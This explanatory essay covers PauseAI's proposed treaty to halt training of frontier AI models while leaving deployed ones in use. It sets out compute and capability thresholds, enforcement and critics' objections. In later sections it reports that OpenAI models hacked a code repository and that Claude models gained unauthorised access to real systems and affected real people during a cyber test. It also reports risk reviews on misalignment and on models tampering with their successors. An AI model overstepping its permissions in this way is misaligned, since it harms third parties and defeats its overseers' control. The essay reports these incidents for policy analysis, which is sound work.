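# PauseAI's case for pausing new frontier training rather than withdrawing deployed models

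## What PauseAI is and what its treaty would do

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that campaigns for an international treaty against training more powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its demand mainly concerns the training of new frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

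PauseAI's proposal targets training. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. These numbers are fixed when training ends, and the finished model can then be deployed, which means making it available to the public or inside a company. A government could therefore forbid new training runs without withdrawing existing chatbots, which is roughly what PauseAI wants. PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal, and that it does not think current models threaten human survival.

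### Origins and organisation

The idea of a pause made headlines two months before PauseAI was founded. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

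Meindertsma, who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put his job as head of a software firm on hold that spring. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI adopted the letter's GPT-4 threshold but dropped its time limit. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* describes the organisation's proposed pause as "of indeterminate length", in contrast to the letter's six months.

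Meindertsma now chairs the board. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and led the French branch, became chief executive in late 2025, as PauseAI announced in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The movement is small. In September 2025 PauseAI reported just over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and a grant from the Future of Life Institute. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds by da Rui and Fournes, reports that PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023 and that its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

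PauseAI consists of one international organisation, also known as PauseAI Global, and national groups that typically have their own websites and legal entities. PauseAI US is a California nonprofit, which PauseAI lists as registered on 24 January 2024. Holly Elmore founded it after the open letter and runs it. Her post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* calls it "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs". The two organisations share the central demand. PauseAI US also works for an international treaty to pause frontier development, according to Elmore's profile at the Future of Life Institute. But in 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, as discussed in the post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

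### The clauses of the treaty

PauseAI publishes its proposal on a web page that it revises. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from the headline and asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems". In a newer version, dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) names the proposed agency and gives signatory countries additional veto powers. The numerical limits below come from the February 2025 version, and the April 2026 revision may have changed them.

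The treaty would set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The April 2026 text calls the new agency the AI Safety Agency. It would approve new training runs above a certain size, approve deployments, and hold periodic meetings on the progress of safety research. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example threshold for requiring approval, which is low enough that OpenAI's GPT-2 passed it in 2019.

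Far above that line the rule changes from a licence to a ban. No one could train a general AI system unless its safety "can be guaranteed", and a model counts as general AI if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training run takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations;
- its expected capabilities would exceed a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to physics.

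The first two tests overlap because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with 10^12 parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, and a model a tenth of that size reaches it after about 17 trillion. A model with 1 billion parameters would take about 1,700 trillion tokens to reach that level, so in practice it would need the agency's approval but stay far below the compute limit.

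PauseAI added the third test because better algorithms or training data can make a smaller model dangerous. It concedes that a cap on capability is tricky to enforce, since no one can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. With these tests, PauseAI also doesn't have to define "narrow" AI, a definition that developers would have a strong incentive to stretch. Its standard example of AI that the treaty would not restrict is image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

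The two older versions differ most visibly in this third test. The October 2024 version set the limit at any model expected to exceed GPT-4, and the February 2025 version set it at 86% on MMLU. The level hardly changed, since OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, but the new form is easier to enforce because an inspector can check an exam score, whereas people can argue about what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. Leading models have long since passed 86%, so any new frontier training run would now fall under the ban, whatever its size. Critics attack the limits from both sides.

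The deployment clause adds a second check after the one before training. A developer could release a model only after evaluators had found no dangerous capabilities in it, using agreed standards and independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The list of dangerous capabilities could change as AI improves. PauseAI warns in the same clause that "fully relying on model evaluations is not enough", which explains why it also wants a check before training. The proposal has no clause on withdrawing models already in use.

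Two further measures would slow development without a treaty. PauseAI would ban training on copyrighted material and hold the makers of a model liable for crimes that people commit with it.

### Checking compliance

The effectiveness of a ban on training depends on detecting secret training runs. PauseAI lists many ways to do this: tracking GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers, tracing money through financial intelligence, rewarding whistleblowers, and building location tracking and reporting into chips. Most of these target hardware, which is easier to trace than software.

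The plan also relies on the small number of companies that can make the hardware. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* calls ASML a "fundamental choke point" and notes that the Dutch government already requires export permits for these machines. ASML would stop being a choke point if anyone else learned to build them. In December 2025 PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam to demand that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by Meindertsma, develops the same idea into a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power.

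PauseAI proposes punishing countries that break the treaty. It thinks economic sanctions may be enough but that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases". It claims only that GPU tracking would catch "at least some" underground development, and argues that secret projects would be rarer once no one could run them as a business.

Hardware tracking would also work only for a limited time. Better chips and algorithms make training cheaper every year, and PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Inspectors would then have no large data centre to inspect. PauseAI therefore asks governments to consider two longer-term restrictions.

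One measure is a limit on publishing new training algorithms and runtime improvements, which get more out of a finished model. PauseAI's example is the Transformer, the published design behind nearly all recent progress. In 2025 PauseAI compared enforcement to the ban on illegal pornography; in its 2026 text it cites biosecurity as a field that has restricted dangerous research quite effectively. The other measure would limit hardware by restricting lithography, chip design and new kinds of computer, such as photonic and quantum machines. This would reduce hardware overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and could allow a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Both measures would affect ordinary science and industry much more than the ban on large training runs, and PauseAI admits that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on compute.

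### One country or all of them

In both older versions, PauseAI writes that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", and it singles out the United States, or California, as home to virtually all leading AI companies. It then says that the pause must be global, because no one can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on.

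Those two statements are compatible if a national pause is a first step that cannot last alone. But the first statement is harder to reconcile with PauseAI's discussion of how a pause might go wrong. PauseAI lists a national pause there among the compromises that might be worse than no pause, because "potentially worse actors" could then be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. A government that read both pages would not know whether PauseAI wanted it to act alone.

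Elmore wrote in an online discussion that she has an international pause in mind, and that the sentence about individual countries expresses each actor's moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities whether or not the others do. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that unilateral pauses would still make the world safer than no pauses. If American companies stopped, she argued, their competitors would have no frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights.

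Another participant expected the opposite net effect. Foreign laboratories would slow down somewhat, but the American lead would still shrink, leaving the United States less room to stop later, when stopping matters most. The disagreement is largely empirical, about how much foreign laboratories depend on American ones, and Elmore's moral point does not resolve it.

The international organisation has since focused on a global pause. Da Rui and Fournes agree that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer" and describe the goal as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. Recent protests reflect this goal. In February 2026 PauseAI called a demonstration outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open treaty negotiations. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the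 French branch had called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one.

PauseAI has changed its mind about how to get such a treaty. In October 2024 it hoped to get one through the international AI safety summits that began in Britain in 2023, and wanted every UN member state to sign it. By February 2025 three summits had produced nothing legally binding. PauseAI then asked for a new treaty-making process that would include the United States and China, take less than the usual years of negotiation, win support from all countries, and give no single country a veto. It did not explain how such a process would work, and the last two requirements are hard to reconcile.

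### When the pause would end

The pause has no end date. It would end when two conditions hold, one about safety and one about control.

PauseAI words the safety condition in more than one way. Its treaty text requires safety to be "guaranteed". Elsewhere it says that development should resume once "provably safe AI" is possible, and also that there should be a "good enough consensus" that developers know how to build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, however powerful it becomes. Such a consensus might come decades before a proof. The February 2025 text includes no vote or procedure for declaring the condition met. It would still allow some progress in the meantime, since the agency could approve particular training runs whose safety it could assure, and researchers could learn from those.

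PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for any one company or country to control, so even a demonstrably safe one would need strong democratic control before anyone built or deployed it. The April 2026 text provides for this control by letting a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system and object to details such as the instructions it receives or "the values instilled in it".

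PauseAI accepts that the first condition may never hold. It writes that the alignment problem might be unsolvable, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". For the same reason, it removed the word "temporary" from its public statement in September 2025, after some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. PauseAI said its position had not changed. It suggests that if safety research stalled for good, people could still try to augment their own intelligence with other technologies.

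## Why PauseAI leaves existing models in use

People would keep using existing AI models however long the pause lasted. PauseAI defends this only in scattered remarks on its website, in interviews with Elmore, and by individual organisers. Part of the case is inferred from how the movement campaigns.

### PauseAI's statements about existing AI

PauseAI comes closest to explaining why it leaves existing models in use in its FAQ, where it reassures readers about current models and says that most of the next ones probably won't threaten human survival either. It fears that one eventually will if developers keep building more powerful systems. The latest event dated on the page is from September 2023, when GPT-4 was still the strongest model available, so this answer is weak evidence of what PauseAI thinks about the models of late 2026.

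One of the eight values on PauseAI's website is "Using AI is ok". The organisation uses AI models to translate the site and help improve it technically, and it wants to avoid "purity spirals" about being against AI, in which members compete to be the strictest until a moderate view looks like betrayal. This value concerns members' conduct, covers only uses that help the movement, and doesn't settle whether the models are safe. Still, PauseAI would find it awkward to campaign for the removal of models it relies on to translate its website.

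Supporters defend the distinction in public. After the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, a commenter writing on PauseAI's behalf objected to the label "anti-AI" and said the movement was "anti-AGI", which was completely different. Transformer updated the article to clarify that the groups it covered do not all oppose every form of AI.

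PauseAI does not appear to have published a position on withdrawing deployed models. It doesn't discuss recalling them in its FAQ, on its values page or in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its treaty.

### The argument for acting at the training run

Elmore made the argument more fully in two podcast interviews in early 2024, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* on the Future of Life Institute Podcast and *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* on The Inside View. The international organisation makes several of the same points on its pages.

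PauseAI argues that the catastrophic danger lies in systems no one has built yet. Elmore therefore defines the pause as a halt to developing "more advanced AI than we currently have", meaning training that takes significantly more resources. When she talks to the public, she grants that people may get some benefit from today's products, then asks what would happen if the same companies made something far more powerful that no one could control.

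She acknowledged on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that AI has already done some harm and that a pause wouldn't stop it, but said a pause would keep it from getting worse. She also considers a pause the only measure that works against every AI harm that hasn't happened yet, from job losses to extinction. People who disagree about which of these matters most can therefore support the same demand.

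In an online discussion in spring 2024, Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who leads PauseAI's British group according to Transformer, said he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction from each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI. He guessed that GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, carried about that much risk, so he would have been content for a pause to begin after its release. He would accept a higher risk if someone had a concrete plan for using AI against other threats to humanity, such as pandemics.

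Another participant found this astonishing, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths. A third put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1%, a hundred times Miller's limit. Miller was speaking for himself, and the figures on both sides are guesses. But his reasoning shows why someone in the movement might leave old models alone. He attributes the risk to each new model and weighs it against what that model would add. By his reckoning, the time to stop has passed, because OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and then stronger models.

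PauseAI also argues that no one can tell in advance which training run will produce the dangerous system. Elmore compares AI development to driving towards a cliff whose position no one knows. She argues that anyone who could say which capabilities signal disaster would already have solved much of the safety problem. She has little faith in evaluations, which she describes as just asking the model things, and she likens training a model and then testing it to clearing a minefield by walking across it.

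For the same reason, Elmore rejects what some researchers call a surgical pause, which would let developers continue until just before models became dangerous. Its supporters expect the last models before that point to teach safety researchers the most. Elmore replied that no one would know when to stop. She also thinks a pause should begin well before the danger point, so that someone who broke the rules with spare chips and a better algorithm would still end up with a model short of it. If the pause began just before that point, a single violation could be enough to produce a dangerous model. PauseAI reasons similarly when it cites Stuart Russell's advice to treat an uncertain deadline as if it were the earliest possible one.

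A large training run is a good point for governments to intervene. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that frontier models cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Such a run also needs the scarce chips that PauseAI's enforcement plan would track. PauseAI thinks non-state groups are unlikely to gather enough resources in secret to train an AGI until at least a decade after the big technology companies could.

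A finished model is much harder to police than a training run, since anyone with a copy can run it on a small fraction of the hardware that produced it. Miller also worried that with a sufficiently capable model, it might be too late to act as soon as training ended, in which case a check before release would also come too late.

### How far the argument protects existing models

This is a good argument for controlling large training runs but a weaker one for leaving existing models in use. If evaluations can't show that the next model is safe, they can't show that existing models are safe either. Elmore herself said that developers may already have made dangerous models without knowing how to test for the danger.

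PauseAI could appeal to experience instead. People have used GPT-4 and its contemporaries for years without a catastrophe, and Elmore mentioned in passing that there are smaller models "we know are okay from just being around for long enough". This argument is reasonable for an old model, but much less reassuring for one released last month or an old one that someone has connected to new tools.

PauseAI also describes the models it wants to restrict as able to "manipulate humans, plan strategically and write code", which fits many existing models. GPT-4 could already write code in 2023. PauseAI presumably means a much higher level of these abilities, but it doesn't say what level.

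Elmore made her case when GPT-4 was at the frontier, and she attached a condition. If developers were already very close to a dangerous model, she said, a pause might be the wrong policy, or might need targeted enforcement against whoever was close. Every stronger model since then has reduced the cushion between existing models and dangerous ones. Someone who believes the models of late 2026 are close to dangerous would therefore need an extra argument for leaving them in use, and Elmore doesn't give one in her interviews.

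### Strategy and precedent

There is probably a political reason too, although PauseAI does not give it as a reason for leaving existing models in use. Many people use AI, and a campaign to take it away from them would lose their support.

Miller has written that AI protesters have an easier task than climate protesters, because they only want to ban a technology that doesn't exist yet, which requires no sacrifice from ordinary people. Elmore spoke to The Inside View about "entanglement with AI", saying that once people have a few good uses for AI, they feel warmer towards it and become less willing to limit it, especially when it meets an emotional need. She recalled that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt they had lost their partners after an update. Da Rui and Fournes make a related point about governments, arguing that the more deeply a company's systems are built into public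 infrastructure, the harder it is for a state to restrain that company.

Elmore concludes from entanglement that the pause should come soon. One can easily infer that the movement should also avoid a fight over models people already depend on.

A training pause is also simpler to campaign for. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and say that PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared. They chose it partly because a movement needs one clear demand rather than a list of hedged options. A demand for withdrawal would immediately raise the question of which models to withdraw. They also count the fear that a mass movement will become anti-AI among the strongest objections to their work. They say that much of PauseAI's structure exists to prevent this, which would be harder if PauseAI campaigned to switch off chatbots.

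Safety research could be another reason to keep existing models. Some researchers object that a pause would deprive them of the advanced models they need to study. Elmore answered that no one yet understands even the smallest models, so researchers could learn plenty from existing ones during a long pause. That wouldn't necessarily require companies to keep selling the models, since a laboratory can study a model that the public can't use.

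The exemption for existing models is older than PauseAI. Days after publishing its open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter did not imply a ban on all AI research or on "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". In the same document, it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to jobs among the harms that AI systems of any capacity create, and said that work on these harms was compatible with work on future risks. The letter, however, was aimed at the very few developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4.

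Judging by its FAQ, PauseAI took this exemption from the letter, though it has never stated it as plainly. The exemption also matters more in an indefinite pause than in a six-month one, because existing models might remain the best available for decades while users kept finding new things to do with them. PauseAI recognises this problem in its treaty text, where it warns that some runtime innovations "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". It proposes limiting the publication of such innovations, but would leave the models themselves in use.

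### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

The treaty's wording is hardest to apply to models that are above its limits but already exist. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released one of these, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and Meta cannot recall it. It has about 4.05 × 10^11 parameters (N), and Meta trained it on about 1.56 × 10^13 tokens (D). The usual estimate of its training compute is therefore:

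6 × N × D = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the treaty's limit of 10^25 floating-point operations, although the model has fewer than half the parameters that the treaty allows. Because exceeding one limit is enough to require a safety guarantee, Meta would have to guarantee the model's safety before training it under the treaty.

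But Meta had finished Llama 3.1 405B before PauseAI published either the October 2024 or the February 2025 version. Both versions ban training, and neither extends the ban to training runs already completed. On the most natural reading, the model could stay in use.

The clause on deployment makes this less certain because PauseAI does not define deployment. If the word covers only a model's first release, Llama 3.1 405B would never need approval. If it also covers continued supply, every company that offers the model would have to apply to the agency, and a refusal would amount to withdrawal. On a middle reading, existing services could continue, but a company that built a new one on Llama after the treaty took effect would need permission. A refusal could stop companies from hosting the model but could not erase copies people had already downloaded.

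It is also unclear how PauseAI's compute limit applies to fine-tuning, the further training by which users adapt a finished model to their own purposes. The limit covers models that "have more than 10^25 FLOPs used for training", but PauseAI does not specify whether that means one run or all the training a model has ever had. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on its medical records. The new run might use a tiny amount of compute, but the resulting model's total would be slightly more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the total counts, the hospital would be breaking the ban. If only the new run counts, the hospital would probably still need the agency's approval, because the model has about 400 times as many parameters as PauseAI's example threshold of 1 billion.

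The same ambiguity affects companies that run chatbots, because they also use further training to correct faults in released models. Under a strict reading, those models could stay in use but companies could not correct them this way. It is hard to believe that PauseAI wants this result, which it could prevent by adding a sentence that exempts small amounts of additional training.

PauseAI promises in its FAQ that "almost all" existing AI would be legal, which implies that some would not be, but it doesn't name the exceptions. Most AI systems are small or narrow, such as spam filters and image classifiers, so almost all AI could remain legal even if every leading chatbot became illegal. The obvious candidates for the exceptions are the largest general models, which are what most people now think of as AI.

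The answer matters more for the much stronger models of late 2026. A ban on new training would not affect them either, because their developers have finished training them. Unlike Llama, though, many of them run only on their developers' own servers, so a government could order a company to switch them off. The older treaty texts give the agency no power to do this. The agency could block a model before release, but PauseAI doesn't explain what would happen if a model passed its evaluation and later turned out to be dangerous. PauseAI added a veto in April 2026, but it concerns the deployment of safe superhuman systems and doesn't address this problem.

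Talking to The Inside View about what governments should prepare for, Elmore asked whether they had any way to "pull a kill switch" and stop models that appeared dangerous. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the federal government order the shutdown of AI systems that threaten the public. OpenAI had recently admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code. PauseAI could add a similar power to its treaty without giving up its argument about training, since a government with the authority to shut down a particular model can still leave the others in use.

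## Objections that a training pause does too little or too much

Some critics of PauseAI's proposal think it is reckless to leave existing models running, or to set the limit on new ones as high as PauseAI does. Others think a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

### The case that it does too little

StopAI, an American protest group that two former PauseAI participants founded in 2024, wants governments to "destroy any existing general-purpose AI model", by which it means any model at least as capable as GPT-4. Governments would first destroy every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI would only ban new training above that level. Governments would then phase out every network trained with more than 10^12 FLOP, ideally without causing infrastructure to collapse, though StopAI prefers a collapse to human extinction.

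The second limit is ten trillion times lower than the first. StopAI thinks it would allow some specialised tools, but an ordinary image classifier takes roughly a million times that much computation to train. The cap would therefore end the cancer-diagnosis software that PauseAI cites as harmless. StopAI may have confused operations per second with total operations, since it compares its cap to the speed of IBM's Watson computer.

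StopAI wants existing models destroyed because it believes they could in principle learn to automate AI research and so lead quickly to superintelligence. It also argues that the ban should be permanent because no experiment could prove such a system would stay safe forever. On its page about how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI addresses permanence but not the destruction of models. It cites Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until all AI development became taboo, leaving people to face other existential risks without AI's help. To prevent this, PauseAI proposes stating in advance when development should resume and restricting only the largest general models.

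Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that a six-month pause was far too weak. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wanted governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, which he described as places where companies refine their most powerful systems. He did not ask anyone to delete models, but closing all the clusters would take most popular chatbots offline because they run on large clusters too. The model files would survive, and people could still run the smaller ones on smaller machines.

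MIRI researchers have since written a treaty that is more lenient toward existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Those facilities could keep running existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was training new ones. People could still use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, though training it again would be illegal.

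Even researchers who think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone are willing to leave today's models in use. They differ from PauseAI mainly in wanting a lower cap on training compute and much tighter control of research, with compliance checked through interviews and whistleblowers. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms will make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable every year. PauseAI accepts the point about algorithms, which is why its proposed treaty includes a capability test.

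### The case that it does too much

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause could damage AI safety research. Alignment researchers learn by trying an idea on a model, watching how the model misbehaves and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, she cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and, in her view, worked on theories that turned out to be mostly useless or misleading.

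PauseAI replies that the agency could approve some larger training runs if it could assure their safety. This is only a partial answer, because researchers would most want to study the models whose safety nobody can assure. Since 2023, stronger models have misbehaved in ways GPT-4 was too weak to show. Researchers learned from them, which supports half of Belrose's argument, but the misbehavior also makes her optimism about alignment look premature. A pause that began now would at least leave researchers with far better models to study than GPT-4.

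Belrose's second argument is that a pause would create a hardware overhang. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Developers could then make a sudden leap in AI capabilities, leaving researchers little time to notice and fix faults. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to such leaps. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage it.

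PauseAI quotes the overhang argument on its page and calls it "a serious concern", although it thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and it would keep the pause in place until developers knew how to build safe AI, however good chips became. This works if governments decide when the pause ends, but not if the treaty collapses because a large country leaves. Comparisons with other technologies may not be reassuring either. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expects many technologies not to develop an overhang because their progress is limited by research into the technology itself. The commenter suggested that AI might instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

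Belrose also expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, so the least cautious developers would carry on abroad or in secret. She feared that a world authority strong enough to prevent this could become a permanent tyranny. PauseAI proposes to address the first problem with its treaty and by tracking chips. It concedes that less safety-minded companies could catch up during a pause of fixed length, but argues that its conditions would stop them from building anything unsafe afterwards. It has no real answer to the fear of tyranny, beyond noting that it does not propose to concentrate AI development in a single organisation.

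Governments might also adopt something much weaker than PauseAI wants. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, participants disagreed about whether a politically achievable pause would leave out export controls and limits on the models companies use internally. One pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres includes export controls. PauseAI expects compromise and hopes to limit the damage by stating its demands clearly and consistently, but this seems a weak safeguard.

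Other critics would accept a pause but want test results to trigger it. Under this conditional pause, a developer would have to stop once a model passed an agreed danger threshold, for example by completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. The developer could continue only after showing it had the risk under control. Researchers would have stronger models to study, and people who oppose stopping now might agree not to build something tests had shown to be dangerous. But the rule would be harder to explain than a fixed limit and easier for companies to game.

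Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he wants to slow AI development, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

PauseAI answers that nobody can locate the danger point in advance, and a recent example supports this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data when it assessed the company's models as they stood on 15 July 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold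 for automating AI research. If expert reviewers still can't be sure almost four months later, a pause that depends on such a threshold could easily start late.

A narrower objection is that developers should not need the agency's approval to train a model with only 1 billion parameters, PauseAI's example threshold. Many hobbyists and university groups work with such models. Scher and colleagues are stricter than PauseAI about large models, yet they would let anyone use up to about 10^22 FLOP without approval, enough to train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens (6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^12 ≈ 10^22).

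PauseAI warns that small models can become dangerous too, which is a reason to watch them but doesn't justify an approval threshold this low. The objection seems right, and PauseAI could accept it by raising the threshold without changing the ban.

### Are existing models dangerous enough to withdraw?

If a model already in use could cause a catastrophe, a pause on new training would come too late. In a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out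 misalignment". Their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The judgement that models are safe mainly because they are weak favours PauseAI for now. If it is right, pausing the training of stronger models would preserve that protection, and withdrawing existing ones would add little. But the judgement applies to models as of July, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

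Existing models have already caused problems outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

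Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. None of these incidents was catastrophic. They are a good reason for governments to be able to shut down a particular model, but a weak reason to withdraw every chatbot.

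Withdrawing models from the public might also leave the greater danger in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, because a model that works on AI research inside a laboratory has more opportunity to tamper with its successors. A government worried about this would have to restrict internal use as well.

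The case for withdrawing a model would be very strong if testers showed that it could carry out every step of a catastrophic attack with its safeguards on. Showing that a model is safe would be harder. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a reassuring result would require better tests.

### Do existing models drive progress without new training runs?

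During a pause, existing models could help AI advance in at least four ways. Developers can let a model compute for longer on each question, so that it tries many answers and checks them. Belrose noted that better chips make this cheaper every year. Developers can also use models to write the code for AI research, train one model on another's outputs (distillation), and spend the revenue from existing models on further work.

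Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, and PauseAI's limit on expected exam scores would cover a strong distilled model of any size. Revenue would matter less if companies could not spend it on larger training runs, though it could still pay for chips, researchers and lobbying. Longer computation and AI-written research code are harder for PauseAI to deal with, because its proposed limit on publishing such improvements would not stop a company from using its own discoveries in private.

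In a small recent test case, Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the availability of its current models. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

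The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

A global halt could slow progress more than a gap in Anthropic's training alone. Anthropic's competitors are still training, and Anthropic will start its own run in January, using whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. In an indefinite global pause, nobody could use those lessons to train a larger model. The estimate also comes from a forecasting model, not a measurement. It supports only the narrower point that research can continue for a while without a new pretraining run.

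Lifland also estimated the effect of making companies wait before using a new model to improve its successors. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These estimates are not directly comparable with those for a single six-week delay, because the waits are repeated, but they suggest that companies' use of their own models is an important reason progress is fast. Governments could restrict that use without taking chatbots away from anyone. Lifland wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

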